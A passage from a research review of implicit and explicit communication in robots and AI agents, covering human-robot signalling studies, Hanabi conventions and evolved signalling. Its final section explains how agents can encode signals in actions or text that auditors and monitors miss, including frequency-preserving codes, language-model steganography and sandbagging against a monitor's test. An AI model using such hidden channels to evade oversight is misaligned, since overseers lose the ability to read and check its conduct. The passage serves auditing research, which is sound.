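The added cues saved the most time when errors occurred. The third row exaggerates this saving, because those sessions had at most 6 errors with the cues and up to 11 without them. Breazeal and colleagues did not test the times for statistical significance, but sessions with at least one error averaged 107 seconds with the cues and 246 without them. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large even for such a small sample.

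In the videos, people kept pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button. If the robot was staring at the red button when they wanted to teach it "blue", they taught it "red" instead. In the other condition, people often didn't discover that the robot had missed a label until they asked it to press the button. Leonardo once nodded by accident after a lesson, and because of this false cue the person took longer than usual to realise that it hadn't learned the label.

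One robot revealed its failures immediately and the other only when asked, so people did not get the same information at the same time in the two conditions. The shrug, like a nod, also counts as an explicit signal here. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prompt feedback helps, but not that gaze works better than other channels. A buzzer that sounded at every failed recognition might have saved much of the same time.

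Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016), in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, also found that such cues help most when a task is hard. They made a task harder by giving people more steps to memorise or by interrupting them. The robot's nonverbal behaviour had little effect when the task was easy, but it improved recall and shortened completion times when the task was hard.

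### Clearer motion without any message

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether legible motion helps people who are working with a robot rather than watching a video. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three types of robot motion: predictable motion, which was efficient; legible motion, which was exaggerated; and *functional* motion, which reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist about on the way. The researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths.

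All the reaches lasted equally long. In the third order, the important test, the two possible cups stood close together. People identified the correct cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and took much longer with functional motion than with either. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

The earlier start did not significantly reduce total task time (p = 0.27). Some people used part of the time they had gained to look back at the robot and check their guess. However, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. A sign test on that count gives p ≈ 0.008, so legible motion probably saved a small amount of time that the comparison of averages did not detect.

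This is the cleanest comparison in this group of studies because only the shape of the path changed, while the channel, goal and duration stayed the same. But it did not include an explicit signal, and having the robot name the colour as it set off might have worked better than all three kinds of motion.

### Deciding who goes first

In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) combined a robot's motion with an explicit signal. A person and a small wheeled robot crossed paths at right angles, and one had to let the other go first. The person wore a device that gave one long vibration if the robot was going first and three short ones if it was going to yield.

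The robot's planner predicts what the person will believe about its intention:

P(intention | path, vibration) ∝ P(path | intention) × P(vibration | intention) × P(intention)

The planner assumes that the effect of a vibration fades. With two equally likely intentions and no information from the path, the person's confidence in the signalled one after t seconds is

(A e^(−t/M) + 1) / (A e^(−t/M) + 2)

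where A sets the initial strength of the signal and M how slowly it fades. If A were 18, she would be 95% sure at first, 88% sure after M seconds, and eventually back at 50%. Each vibration also carries a fixed penalty, so the robot uses one only when it expects a benefit. In simulation, it did so only from starting positions where it was unclear who would reach the crossing first.

Twelve people tried three versions of the robot. The first only avoided collisions, the second planned its motion using a model of the person, and the third could also vibrate a device.

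| | Collision avoidance | Planned motion | Planned motion and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person goes first when the robot means to yield | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Person goes first when the robot means to go first | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Person's path when the robot means to yield | 6.79 m | 6.62 m | 6.42 m |
| Person's path when the robot means to go first | 6.91 m | 6.68 m | 6.64 m |

When the robot meant to yield, planned motion accounted for most of the improvement. The robot slowed down earlier, and people understood that it would yield. Che and colleagues report that both planned versions did significantly better than collision avoidance in this case, but report no significant difference between the two. When the robot meant to go first, planned motion left people unsure what it would do, and only the vibration made its intent clear. This may be because a robot that is going first keeps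 driving, and so does one that will yield but has not started to slow down.

Motion also worked better for some people than for others. Bold participants learned that the robot would slow down for them. Timid ones kept their distance, so the robot sometimes did not need to slow down and never gave the signal.

The conditions again differed in content and timing as well as channel. The vibration signalled the robot's intention directly, usually early in the encounter, while the path revealed it gradually. The researchers had also taught all participants what the vibrations meant. Participants could still learn to read the motion, because they had ten practice trials with each version and were told the robot's intention after each trial. No condition combined vibration with ordinary collision avoidance, so the experiment can't show how much the planned motion added to the vibration.

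### Automated vehicles and pedestrians

Pedestrians face the same decision when a driverless car approaches. Engineers have proposed *external human-machine interfaces* (eHMIs), lights or displays on the outside of the car that show what it will do, but many researchers doubt that pedestrians need them. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, counts 88 studies of implicit cues such as braking and describes an ongoing debate about whether these are more reliable than displays. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that pedestrians decide mainly from a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion, and that displays shorten a crossing by about one second. It adds that saving so little time may not justify the expense.

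A display may be more useful for information that a car's movement conveys badly. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), an automated vehicle communicated how confident it was, either with an explicit message or through the way it slowed down. Participants understood the explicit messages consistently, but found the braking harder to interpret when confidence was low. The researchers suggest that this was because the braking became irregular, which people could misread. They also acknowledge that the vehicle slowed down more steadily and naturally in the explicit conditions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the smoother braking.

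Instructions given before an experiment can confound its results. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, participants read in advance that a light strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. They did not have to work out what the light meant, and it could blink before the car had visibly slowed. This is a reasonable way to test a future in which everyone knows the signal, but it does not show whether a pedestrian seeing the light for the first time would understand it.

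A "walk" sign on one car can also mislead a pedestrian, because it gives no information about a car in the next lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses virtual reality and eye tracking to study whether displays distract or mislead pedestrians on multi-lane streets. It compares no display with *allocentric* displays, which describe what the vehicle is doing, and *egocentric* ones, which tell the pedestrian what to do. This distinction matters when comparing displays with motion, because braking shows what the car is doing but doesn't tell anyone to cross.

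### Announcing the next move

Two studies from 2026 compared several kinds of signal on the same robot. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot. In the videos, Spot was near a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person watched ten of the 78 videos and predicted the robot's next action by choosing from six answers, including "other".

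| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body language | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Without a signal, people were right no more often than chance (17%). Body language roughly tripled that accuracy but was much less effective than words. Combining implicit and explicit signals that agreed did not improve on explicit signals alone.

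Cohen and colleagues matched the content of their signals better than most studies, because each signal stood for the same intended action. The text still had an advantage, because it read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so viewers only had to match the words. A crouch could plausibly mean either "stop" or "let the pedestrian go ahead".

The study also has less to do with implicit communication than its vocabulary suggests. The robot's path stayed the same within each scenario, so the result doesn't show how well people would read a path planned to be legible. The body language consisted of leans, arm movements, bows and crouches, and a bow, like Leonardo's shrug, is an explicit signal made with the body.

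Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared two explicit signalling systems on a wheeled robot. One used coloured lights, and the other used a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which turned its head, gestured and spoke. The study had usable data from 97 participants online and 139 at a science museum in Munich.

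| Message | Recognised with lights | Recognised with head, gestures and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Upcoming turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The humanoid did better on all three, although people recognised a red light as an error fairly well. The "turn" result is weaker than it looks, because the only answer about turning was that the robot had "announced to turn". People did not have to say which way it would turn, even though the pointing gesture was meant to show the direction.

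The lights scored higher than the humanoid on a fourth message, that something was blocking the robot's path, but the answer options may have contributed to the gap. In an exploratory analysis, 77% of people chose the intended answer, "error", when they saw the lights, compared with 54% when the humanoid gestured and spoke and 28% when it gestured silently. The humanoid asked people to clear the obstacle, and the options included "tried to get attention" but nothing about a blocked path, so someone who understood the request could easily have given a "wrong" answer. The lower score for silent gestures suggests that people relied heavily on the humanoid's words to understand it.

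Schreiter and colleagues also found that people understood the robot much worse in person. The average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. The museum visitors were not the same people as the online participants and watched in groups of 5 to 30, so physical presence was not the only difference. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the exact percentages in the Spot study, which used only videos.

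### Which signal suited which task

Motion was enough when people were already watching the robot and had only a few possibilities to distinguish, as in the tea task. Slowing down early also worked fairly well for offering someone the right of way.

People needed an explicit signal when no distinctive movement showed the robot's intention or condition, such as when it meant to go first at the crossing. A robot that has stopped because of a fault also looks like one that is waiting, and exaggerating its path can't easily make the difference clear.

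The strongest evidence for combining implicit and explicit signals comes from the crossing experiment, where people understood the robot best when it used both. Similarly, *Multimodal Interaction and Intention Communication for Industrial Robots* (2025) reports that people found objects and goal points faster when a factory robot's gaze supported its spoken instructions. The gaze may have added information here too, since it can show exactly where an object is. Motion can add little when words already state the next action in full, as in the Spot videos.

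A fairer comparison of channels would first measure when observers become, say, 90% sure of a robot's goal from its motion alone, then have another group hear the goal at exactly that moment. Robot designers have no reason to delay speech in this way, since being able to speak before moving is a real advantage. The difference in timing is a confound mainly when researchers claim that one channel is inherently clearer than another.

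### Where ratings and performance disagree

People's opinions of a robot did not reliably match how well they understood it. In Breazeal and colleagues' study, participants finished sooner with the added cues but did not rate the interaction more effective. They did rate the robot easier to understand, although the reported statistic, t(11) = −1.88, is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test.

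In the tea task, 12 of 18 people preferred the legible robot, but their ratings of its fluency, trustworthiness and safety were not significantly higher than for the predictable one. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some remembered the predictable robot's efficient path as heading for the wrong cup at first. When Dragan and colleagues showed videos to 16 other people who didn't have to infer the goal, about 70% said the efficient path better matched what they expected. People who need to know a robot's goal seem to mistake motion that is easy to read for motion they would have predicted.

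In the crossing experiment, trust rose from 3.3 out of 7 with collision avoidance to 4.6 with planned motion, and to 6.6 when vibration was added. The researchers measured trust with a single question and call the measurement exploratory. When the robot meant to go first, the vibration shortened participants' paths by only 4 cm on average, so participants may have valued knowing what the robot would do more than saving effort.

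People's own accounts of which signals they rely on are also uncertain evidence. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, 24 said they had relied mainly on explicit cues and only 3 solely on the vehicle's motion. Earlier research on ordinary cars suggests that motion matters more than explicit cues, and pedestrians may use it without noticing.

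The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was most worrying in the Spot study. Body language made people's predictions more accurate, but their average confidence fell from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7, and trust did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. People who saw no signal were nearly always wrong but still fairly confident, which near a real robot could lead someone to step into its path.

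## How action signals compare with explicit messages

Experiments with people and robots rarely compare action signals and explicit messages fairly, so it helps to describe both in the same terms. In a Dec-POMDP, an explicit message is an action that changes only what other agents observe and has no effect on the world or the reward.

Some messages do have a price. A radio message drains the battery, for instance, but "left" drains it no more than "right". For any two messages m and m′, with everyone else's actions held fixed,

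T(s, m, s′) = T(s, m′, s′) and R(s, m) = R(s, m′)

The sender may have to pay to speak, but can then choose the content freely. Other choices lie further along the scale:

| Choice | Difference to the world | Difference to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "left" or "right" | None | None |
| Which hint to give in Hanabi | Almost none, since every hint uses one token and one turn | None directly |
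| Which way to push a nearly upright pole in Cartpole | A slightly different angle | Almost none |
| A straight or an exaggerated reach for a cup | A different path | A little extra effort |
| Which way to drift while carrying a table | The table moves left or right | Possibly a collision |

### Capacity, cost and delay

One choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A designer can make a set of messages as large as the hardware allows, but the task determines which actions exist and how many of them do little harm. An explicit channel can still be very narrow. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026), simulated robots had a one-bit radio signal, while each of their two wheels could turn at any speed up to a maximum.

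*Learning from My Partner's Actions* (2019) compares action signals with explicit messages. Two simulated robots carried a table across a plane. In one condition, they exchanged the exact position and shape of the nearest obstacle every T steps. In the other, they sent no messages but took turns as "speaker" and "listener", also swapping every T steps, and the listener learned from the speaker's movements. The teams without messages performed almost as well as the equivalent teams with them. Alternating roles are sufficient when an action can convey everything the speaker sees. A push to the left can show which way is clear, but it can't convey the shape of a complicated obstacle.

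Researchers disagree about whether implicit or explicit communication needs more computing, mainly because they count different things. Wittner calls implicit communication computationally efficient and easy to scale, since agents send no extra messages. If every agent messages every other, 10 agents send 90 messages per step and 100 agents send 9,900. But an agent may also need a lot of computing to infer why its partner acted, as BAD did when it sampled thousands of hands. Wittner adds that implicit methods often perform worse than explicit ones, because an action that has to serve the task and inform a partner may do neither as well as it could.

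*Resilient robot teams* (2022) lists delay, bandwidth and cost among the limits of wireless messages. Anyone watching can see an action at once, but its meaning may take time to become clear. Halfway through the straight reach for a cup described earlier, an observer was only 71% sure of the goal, whereas a message can state the goal before the hand moves.

### Who can observe a signal, and what it could mean

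Anyone with a clear view, including an opponent, can observe an action, while a sender can address a message to specific recipients or encrypt it. *Resilient robot teams* notes that implicit signals may have a shorter range, which makes them better suited to dense groups. However, range depends on the hardware. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that swarm robots often use infrared or visible light for their dedicated channels, and these also work only at short range.

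Agents can recognise a message on a dedicated channel as a signal more easily than they can many actions, but agents that trained separately can still disagree about what the message means. In the table-carrying experiment, the speaker and listener roles gave actions some of the advantage of a dedicated channel, because the listener knew when to treat a movement as informative.

### Passing gradients through the channel

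Explicit messages have a large advantage during training. As Grupen and colleagues note, agents that train together can share gradients directly through their communication channels. Wittner describes a method that uses continuous numbers as messages in training and converts them to discrete symbols afterwards. If L is the team's error, m is Alice's message and θ is a weight in her network, the training software can calculate

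∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

The first factor shows how a slightly different message would have changed the result, and the second shows how to adjust Alice's network to produce that message.

In the earlier game with two doors, Alice and Bob won with probability ½ + 2sr, where s was how reliably Alice stood by the prize and r was how reliably Bob followed her. If she sends messages instead, the gradient of the win probability with respect to s is 2r. This is 0.1 when r = 0.05, and the software can calculate it without playing the game many times. A learner that only compared win rates would need about 10,000 games to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point, which is the size of the improvement it has to detect.

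A gradient does not help if Bob ignores Alice completely, because 2r is then zero. But a newly initialised network's output usually depends at least slightly on each input, so there is usually a gradient to learn from.

When Alice signals through an action, the environment comes between her network and Bob's, and in most environments the software can't calculate how a small change in her action would affect what Bob sees. Mordatch and Abbeel avoided this problem by building an environment where the software could make that calculation.

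### The implicit channel protocol

In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train action signals almost as if they were messages. Their *implicit channel protocol* uses "scouting" actions, such as hints in Hanabi. These actions either have no effect on the state and reward or have the same effect whichever one the agent chooses.

The protocol replaces all the scouting actions in an agent's list of options with a single option, "send information". An agent that chooses this option also chooses a message m, and a fixed map P converts the message into a scouting action:

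action = P(m)

Everyone knows the map from messages to actions and sees the action, so each receiver can recover the message by reversing the map, without working out why the sender acted.

There are two ways to train the agents:

1. **Random map.** The researchers assign one message to each scouting action at random before training. The agents then learn what to say and how to respond. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax picks a single message but still provides an approximate gradient, so the receiver's error can improve the sender.
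2. **Delayed map.** The agents first learn with a real message channel, which may carry more than the scouting actions can. The researchers then compress the messages, assign them to scouting actions, remove the channel and train the agents further.

The first method's gradient becomes inaccurate as soon as the agents change, so the software can use each game only once. In Hanabi, this kind of training took about 150 hours, compared with about 20 for methods that could reuse old games.

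### Results in three games

In the number-guessing game, each of three players has a digit that only the others can see. A hint shows everyone whether one segment of a player's digit is lit on a seven-segment calculator-style display. Agents trained by a standard method took about 12.4 turns to finish without a fixed map and 8.63 with a random map. Three of those turns were guesses, so hints fell from about 9.4 to 5.6.

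A player can choose among 14 hints, which is enough to name any digit. The best code would need only two hints. With a hat code like the one for Hanabi, the first player's hint could tell both teammates their digits, and the second player's hint could then tell the first player theirs. The learned code was much better than no code, but still far from this limit.

In the goal-revealing game, four agents share a 5 × 5 grid, and each can see everyone's goal except its own. On each turn, an agent either moves one cell or reveals a neighbouring cell, showing whether it is anyone's goal. All four revealing actions take one turn, so an agent can convey up to 2 bits through its choice among them without using extra turns. Agents with a random map scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines.

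These two results don't separate the fixed map from the better training, since the baselines had neither the map nor gradients from the receiver.

In four-player Hanabi, the best run averaged 24.91 points, and Wang and colleagues compare this with 23.81 for the best run of SAD. Their best run used the delayed map and also a hat code. Scores reported earlier for other four-player methods show how much the code probably contributed:

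| Method | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, best run | 23.81 | 41.5% |
| WTFWThat, a hand-written hat code | 24.83 | 87.2% |
| Ataraxos, all players searching | 24.85 | 88.4% |
| Implicit channel protocol with a hat code, best run | 24.91 | 91% |

WTFWThat, a hand-written bot that learned nothing, scores 1.02 points more than SAD, while the new method scores 1.10 more. This suggests that most of the gain in Hanabi comes from the agreed hat code and little from learning. Wang and colleagues also trained versions without the hat code, but report a final score only for the version with it. They note that WTFWThat reaches 24.96 when it also searches.

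The hints' literal content still mattered somewhat. When the players were trained again with shuffled pairings of hints and messages, they did better with some pairings than others, although the messages were the same.

This protocol is very close to the message end of the scale. Once an agent has decided to send information, it can choose almost freely among scouting actions. The meaning comes entirely from the map, so a partner without the map can't read it, as with any agreed code. Wang and colleagues leave tasks without suitable scouting actions to future work. Table carrying is one such task, since every step the carriers take moves the table.

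### Robots that evolved both kinds of signal

Some researchers use simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. They test many robot controllers, keep the best, and vary them slightly to produce the next generation. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn (2001) objected to giving robots a dedicated communication channel, because a model that starts with a channel can't explain why robots would begin to send signals or respond to them. Quinn's robots had only short-range infrared sensors and two wheels, and they evolved a simple form of communication through their movements.

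Other experiments provided a communication channel and let its use evolve. According to a summary in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, De Greeff and Nolfi (2010) evolved cooperating robots that reacted appropriately to both explicit signals and implicit ones, in the positional sense of "implicit" that Grupen and colleagues later adopted. The robots also evolved to produce several different signals that carried useful information.

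In *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, Marocco and Nolfi (2006) found that the meaning of their robots' signals depended partly on what the robots could already do. New individual skills also helped new signals develop, and vice versa.

A communication channel can acquire meaning from behaviour. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller describe an experiment with robots that could emit blue light. They report that the robots learned to find food within a few generations while still flashing at random. The light initially indicated food only because the robots gathered there, which made the light brightest near the food and let other robots use it as a cue.

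These results come from small simulated tasks, but they suggest that useful behaviour usually comes first and that signals on a dedicated channel build on it. Evolution may also leave part of a channel unused. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023), foraging agents evolved to communicate about food that was not nearby, but did not use the strength of their signal to do so.

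In Montes-Gonzalez's experiment, two robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each could emit a one-bit signal, and the other could sense its direction and strength. The robots earned fitness only for time spent on the food. When they also had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal completely.

Without the compass, three runs in a small arena did about equally well with different strategies. In one, the robots' signal referred to the food. In another, they transmitted permanently, and in the third they made no use of the signal. The single bit in a permanent transmission never changes, so it carries no information, but the receiver can still tell where its partner is. The transmission uses explicit signalling hardware but works much like a visible position.

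The signal that referred to food worked best when Montes-Gonzalez enlarged the arena. But robots that evolved in the large arena from the start were no more likely to communicate, so a greater need for communication was not enough to produce it. The evidence is thin because there was only one run for the compass and three for each arena.

### Language models that act and send messages

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that worked together in the video game Minecraft. For example, agent A might see an order for a crafting table, while only agent B knows which of them is supposed to build it. A should hand over planks if B is the builder, or the finished table if A is the builder.

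B could infer what to do next from what A hands over, since planks need work and a finished table only needs delivering. But A has to know who the builder is before handing anything over, and B has that information. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that sees the same thing in two equally likely situations requiring different plans can succeed at most half the time. A message from B can tell A who the builder is before either agent wastes any material.

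In GenCoord, agent A sends agent B a message listing the steps A plans to take and the steps it wants B to take. B can accept, refuse or propose a different division of work. After they agree, B's part of the agreement takes effect only when the software has verified that B received the planks from A, so the physical hand-over also confirms that A has done its share.

The researchers compared ways of writing the same proposal, using a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. A compact code achieved the same task success as free-form sentences, with 92.8% less message traffic and 68.2% less time to reach an agreement in the median case. Writing the same fields in JSON, a data format with full labels, took nearly as long as writing free-form text, so the delay came mostly from how much the model had to write. A larger model, DeepSeek, completed nearly all tasks with either the compact code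 or ordinary dialogue, but dialogue needed 2.8 times as many output tokens.

Messages don't change the Minecraft world, but composing them takes time that the model could have spent acting. The experiments compare messages with other messages, so they don't measure how well two agents could cooperate just by watching each other.

### Are actions more credible than words?

People often say that actions are more credible than words because they cost something. An invented example shows that cost is not enough. Suppose Alice gains 5 points if Bob follows her through the left-hand door, whether or not it is safe for him. She can try to convince him in three ways:

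| What Alice does | Cost if the door is safe | Cost if it is unsafe | When she does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "it's safe" | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Pays a fee of 3 points | 3 | 3 | Always |
| Walks through first | 1 | 10 | Only if it is safe |

Bob learns nothing from the fee, although it is expensive, because Alice would pay it in either case. Walking through is convincing because it would cost more than she could gain if she were lying. In general, a signal is credible to someone with different interests if

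cost when true < gain from being believed < cost when false

If Alice and Bob share the reward, she gains nothing by misleading him, so he can believe what she says. Walking through the door first loses her a point without giving him more reason to trust her. The walk would still be useful if she might be mistaken about the door, or if Bob did not understand her words. The possibility of a mistake is also why it makes sense for GenCoord to check that the planks arrived.

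In experiments with evolved robots, signals that carried no penalty were informative only when the robots' interests coincided. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication*, let robots use lights to provide information about food. When the robots in a colony were genetically similar and selection acted on whole colonies, their interests coincided and communication evolved readily. When the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, they evolved deceptive signals and the colonies did worse. The experiments did not vary the penalty for signalling, so they do not show whether a higher penalty would have kept the signals honest.

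*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) reports that the robots with blue lights, which also had conflicting interests, evolved to hide the information their lights gave away near food, but never hid it completely. A robot could change when it flashed, but it had to be near the food to benefit from it, so its position was a credible cue.

Action signals that hardly affect the task are no more credible than words. A Cartpole player could send a false message as easily as a true one, so an observer whose interests differ from the player's should trust these signals least.

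## Why signals carried by actions are hard to inspect

Agents that communicate through their actions leave no messages for an auditor to read. When agents do send messages, an auditor can start by reading them. *CalBench* (2026), for example, tests whether language-model agents reveal private calendar details while they coordinate. In one check, covering 180 games, a separate language model looked for leaks using only the messages that a recipient had received.

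Cooperative agents leave a record of their actions, but nothing in it marks the informative parts. A robot arm that logs its position 100 times a second stores 300 positions during a three-second reach, and the part that shows a partner which cup it is reaching for may be a slight bulge in the first second. Some of the information comes from actions the agent did not take. The BAD agent's partner could infer that its newest card was not a 5 because the agent had done something else instead of protecting that card.

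An action that conveys a signal usually has a task reason too. When two people carry a table and the one in front steps left, there may be an obstacle on the right, her grip may be slipping, or she may want her partner to start turning. All three can be true at once, so a correct explanation of how the step helped the task does not rule out a signal. A similar problem arose in *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), which automatically generated games to test language models. Even after several validation steps, human reviewers often found it unclear how far ordinary play could be distinguished from the behaviour a game was meant to test.

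The meaning of an action also depends on what the agent would have done if its private information had been different. Suppose a warehouse robot sees that an aisle is blocked and takes the long way round. A second robot can infer the blockage from this detour if the first would have gone straight through a clear aisle. If the first robot always takes the long way, the detour conveys nothing, but the day's log looks the same in both cases.

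Finally, the code may be arbitrary. For BAD, a red or yellow hint in Hanabi meant "play your newest card". Nothing in the game's rules suggests that meaning, and an agent from another training run may use the same colours differently. An auditor who has worked out one agent's code may have to start again when developers retrain the agent.

### A code in plain view

Messages recorded separately from actions can still be in a code that no one can read. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of GPT-4o agents played four standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some runs, the instructions told the agents to communicate in each round by sending ten numbers, which had no agreed meaning. The paper describes this as implicit coordination, but in this report's terms the numbers were explicit messages,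 because the agents had a dedicated channel and were told to use it.

Buscemi and colleagues measured how evenly the agents used different numbers, on a scale from 0 (always the same number) to 1 (all numbers equally often). Decimal messages in single-round games scored between 0.39 and 0.54, compared with about 0.96 when agents wrote numbers without being told to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 and 1 together made up 82% of the numbers sent. Agents tended to reuse numbers from the payoff table, but even with that table, the researchers could not tell how the agents chose, combined or interpreted the numbers.

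This shows that the messages had structure, but not that they had meaning. An agent that always sends 5 scores 0 on the scale and conveys nothing, and 5 made up 83% of the numbers in repeated rounds of one game. The effect on behaviour was also small. Over ten rounds, cooperation levels in runs with decimal codes had a correlation of 0.49 with those in runs where agents could talk in English, compared with 0.44 for runs with no communication.

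### When the averages look normal

The coding algorithm of Sokota and colleagues encodes messages in an agent's actions without changing its average action frequencies or task reward. An auditor who looks only at these may therefore see nothing odd, and Sokota and colleagues point out that the sender could deny having communicated.

The guarantee holds only on average over messages, though. In the earlier game with three actions, the sender never took action 2 to send the first message and took it 60% of the time to send the second. The table shows how often an auditor would see action 2.

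| Records the auditor examines | Share of action 2 |
|---|---|
| All games, with the two messages equally common | 30%, as in the policy without a code |
| Games with the first message | 0% |
| Games with the second message | 60% |
| All games, if the second message comes up 80% of the time | 48% |

An auditor who knew the messages and sorted 100 games by message into two equal piles would expect no uses of action 2 in one pile and about 30 in the other. The code is hard to detect only for an auditor who knows neither the private information nor the code. Even that auditor could spot a problem if the messages arrived with unexpected frequencies.

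She could also ask why the agent ever takes action 2, which earns one point less than action 1. That question helps less in a task like Cartpole, where a random choice between moves is unremarkable.

Few teams of agents use a code designed to preserve these averages, so a learned convention may well change how often each action occurs. But the result means that normal-looking frequencies are not evidence that nobody is signalling.

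### What an inspector can do

Better methods exist, but they need more access.

| Method | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Query the sender with altered private observations | A working copy of the policy and a way to construct the altered situations |
| Train a decoder from actions to private information | Many records that include the private information |
| Tabulate responses to each action | Complete records of play and a baseline for comparison |
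| Restrict training so that fewer conventions form | Control over how the agents learn |

An inspector could query Alice's policy by showing her the same Hanabi position repeatedly, changing only the newest card in Bob's hand, and listing the action she chooses for each card. Unlike a game log, this list would show what she would have done if Bob had held a different card.

The list of Alice's actions covers only the positions the inspector tries, and some of those may be impossible. If Bob had held a 5 for the last three turns, Alice might have given a different hint earlier, so changing his card to a 5 now may give a network with memory a history that its own play could never have produced. A change in Alice's action may also be a cue rather than a signal, so the inspector has to repeat the queries with Bob unable to see her action, and test separately whether Bob responds to it.

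An inspector can also alter things that the agent should not be able to see. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) used such a test in *The Convention Gap*. They resampled the game's hidden state to check that their simulated Hanabi players acted only on their own observations. A change in an agent's behaviour would have pointed to information reaching it through a channel outside the game.

If the inspector has records of what each agent privately knew, she can train a decoder, a network that predicts this knowledge from the agent's actions, without having to guess the code in advance. But the decoder may be too weak to find a signal that is there, and even a successful decoder does not show that the agent's partner can read the code.

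Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, separate the information a receiver can use from the information an outsider can recover. They study text in which a language model may have encoded something, but the comparison also works for actions. The receiver and an outsider of similar ability, called the *sentinel*, each attempt a task with and without the signal:

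gap = receiver's improvement − sentinel's improvement

Suppose a red hint raises Bob's chance of playing a good card from 30% to 90%, but raises a capable newcomer's chance only from 30% to 40%. Bob gains 60 percentage points and the newcomer gains 10, so the newcomer misses five-sixths of the hint's benefit to Bob.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained language models to keep track of coin flips using code words. A model that used four code words was 52 percentage points more accurate when it could read its own reasoning. Reading the same reasoning raised accuracy by 37 points for a model that knew two of the words, and by only about 4 for a model that knew none. In another test, the gap between models that knew the code and auditors that didn't shrank when the auditors had longer to think, because they worked out more of the code.

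Another experiment shows that a decoder can miss a real dependence. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of another, without naming the nationality. Both this model and an untrained sentinel could predict the loan decision from a summary 88% of the time, so the code was in use but not hidden from the sentinel. Neither could recover the applicant's nationality, although training had tied the tone to it. An inspector who changed the nationality on an application and asked for a new summary would probably have seen the tone change.

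The method requires the inspector to replay the signal to both observers, test their responses safely, and see the effect before the test ends. Actions do not always meet these conditions. A Hanabi record is easy to replay, but it is hard to give two people exactly the same push on a table. Anwar and colleagues also warn that the gap will be close to zero if the inspector tests the wrong task or the receiver deliberately performs badly.

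**Tabulating responses.** An inspector who has only game records can list what the receiver does after each action. To find out whether a response goes beyond the action's literal content, she needs to know what a literal reader would expect. Fukushima and colleagues calculate this exactly for Hanabi. For every card that someone plays, they work out the probability that it will fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards:

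convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

The gap between the average literal failure probability of plays and their actual failure rate provably approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a clear gap is evidence that the partner's choices revealed more. In human games, plays had an average literal failure probability of 31.4%, but only 5.3% failed. This gap was about 26 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for level 1 of off-belief learning and 21.7 for level 5.

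*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) sorts these plays by situation to find the conventions. When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the literal information gave the play a 41.1% chance of failing, but only 0.8% of such plays failed. The agents were evidently treating a colour hint as "you can play this".

The result depends on how the inspector sorts the plays. Human players sometimes played a card that no hint had touched just after a colour hint about a different card, as in a finesse. These plays had a literal failure probability of 69.6% but failed only 5.7% of the time. A table of only responses to the hinted card would omit them. Timing can also hide conventions. When level-5 agents knew only a card's colour and waited at least two actions before playing it, the gap between the literal failure probability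 and the actual failure rate was about 62 points, compared with only 6.4 points in a broad category for all cards "hinted earlier".

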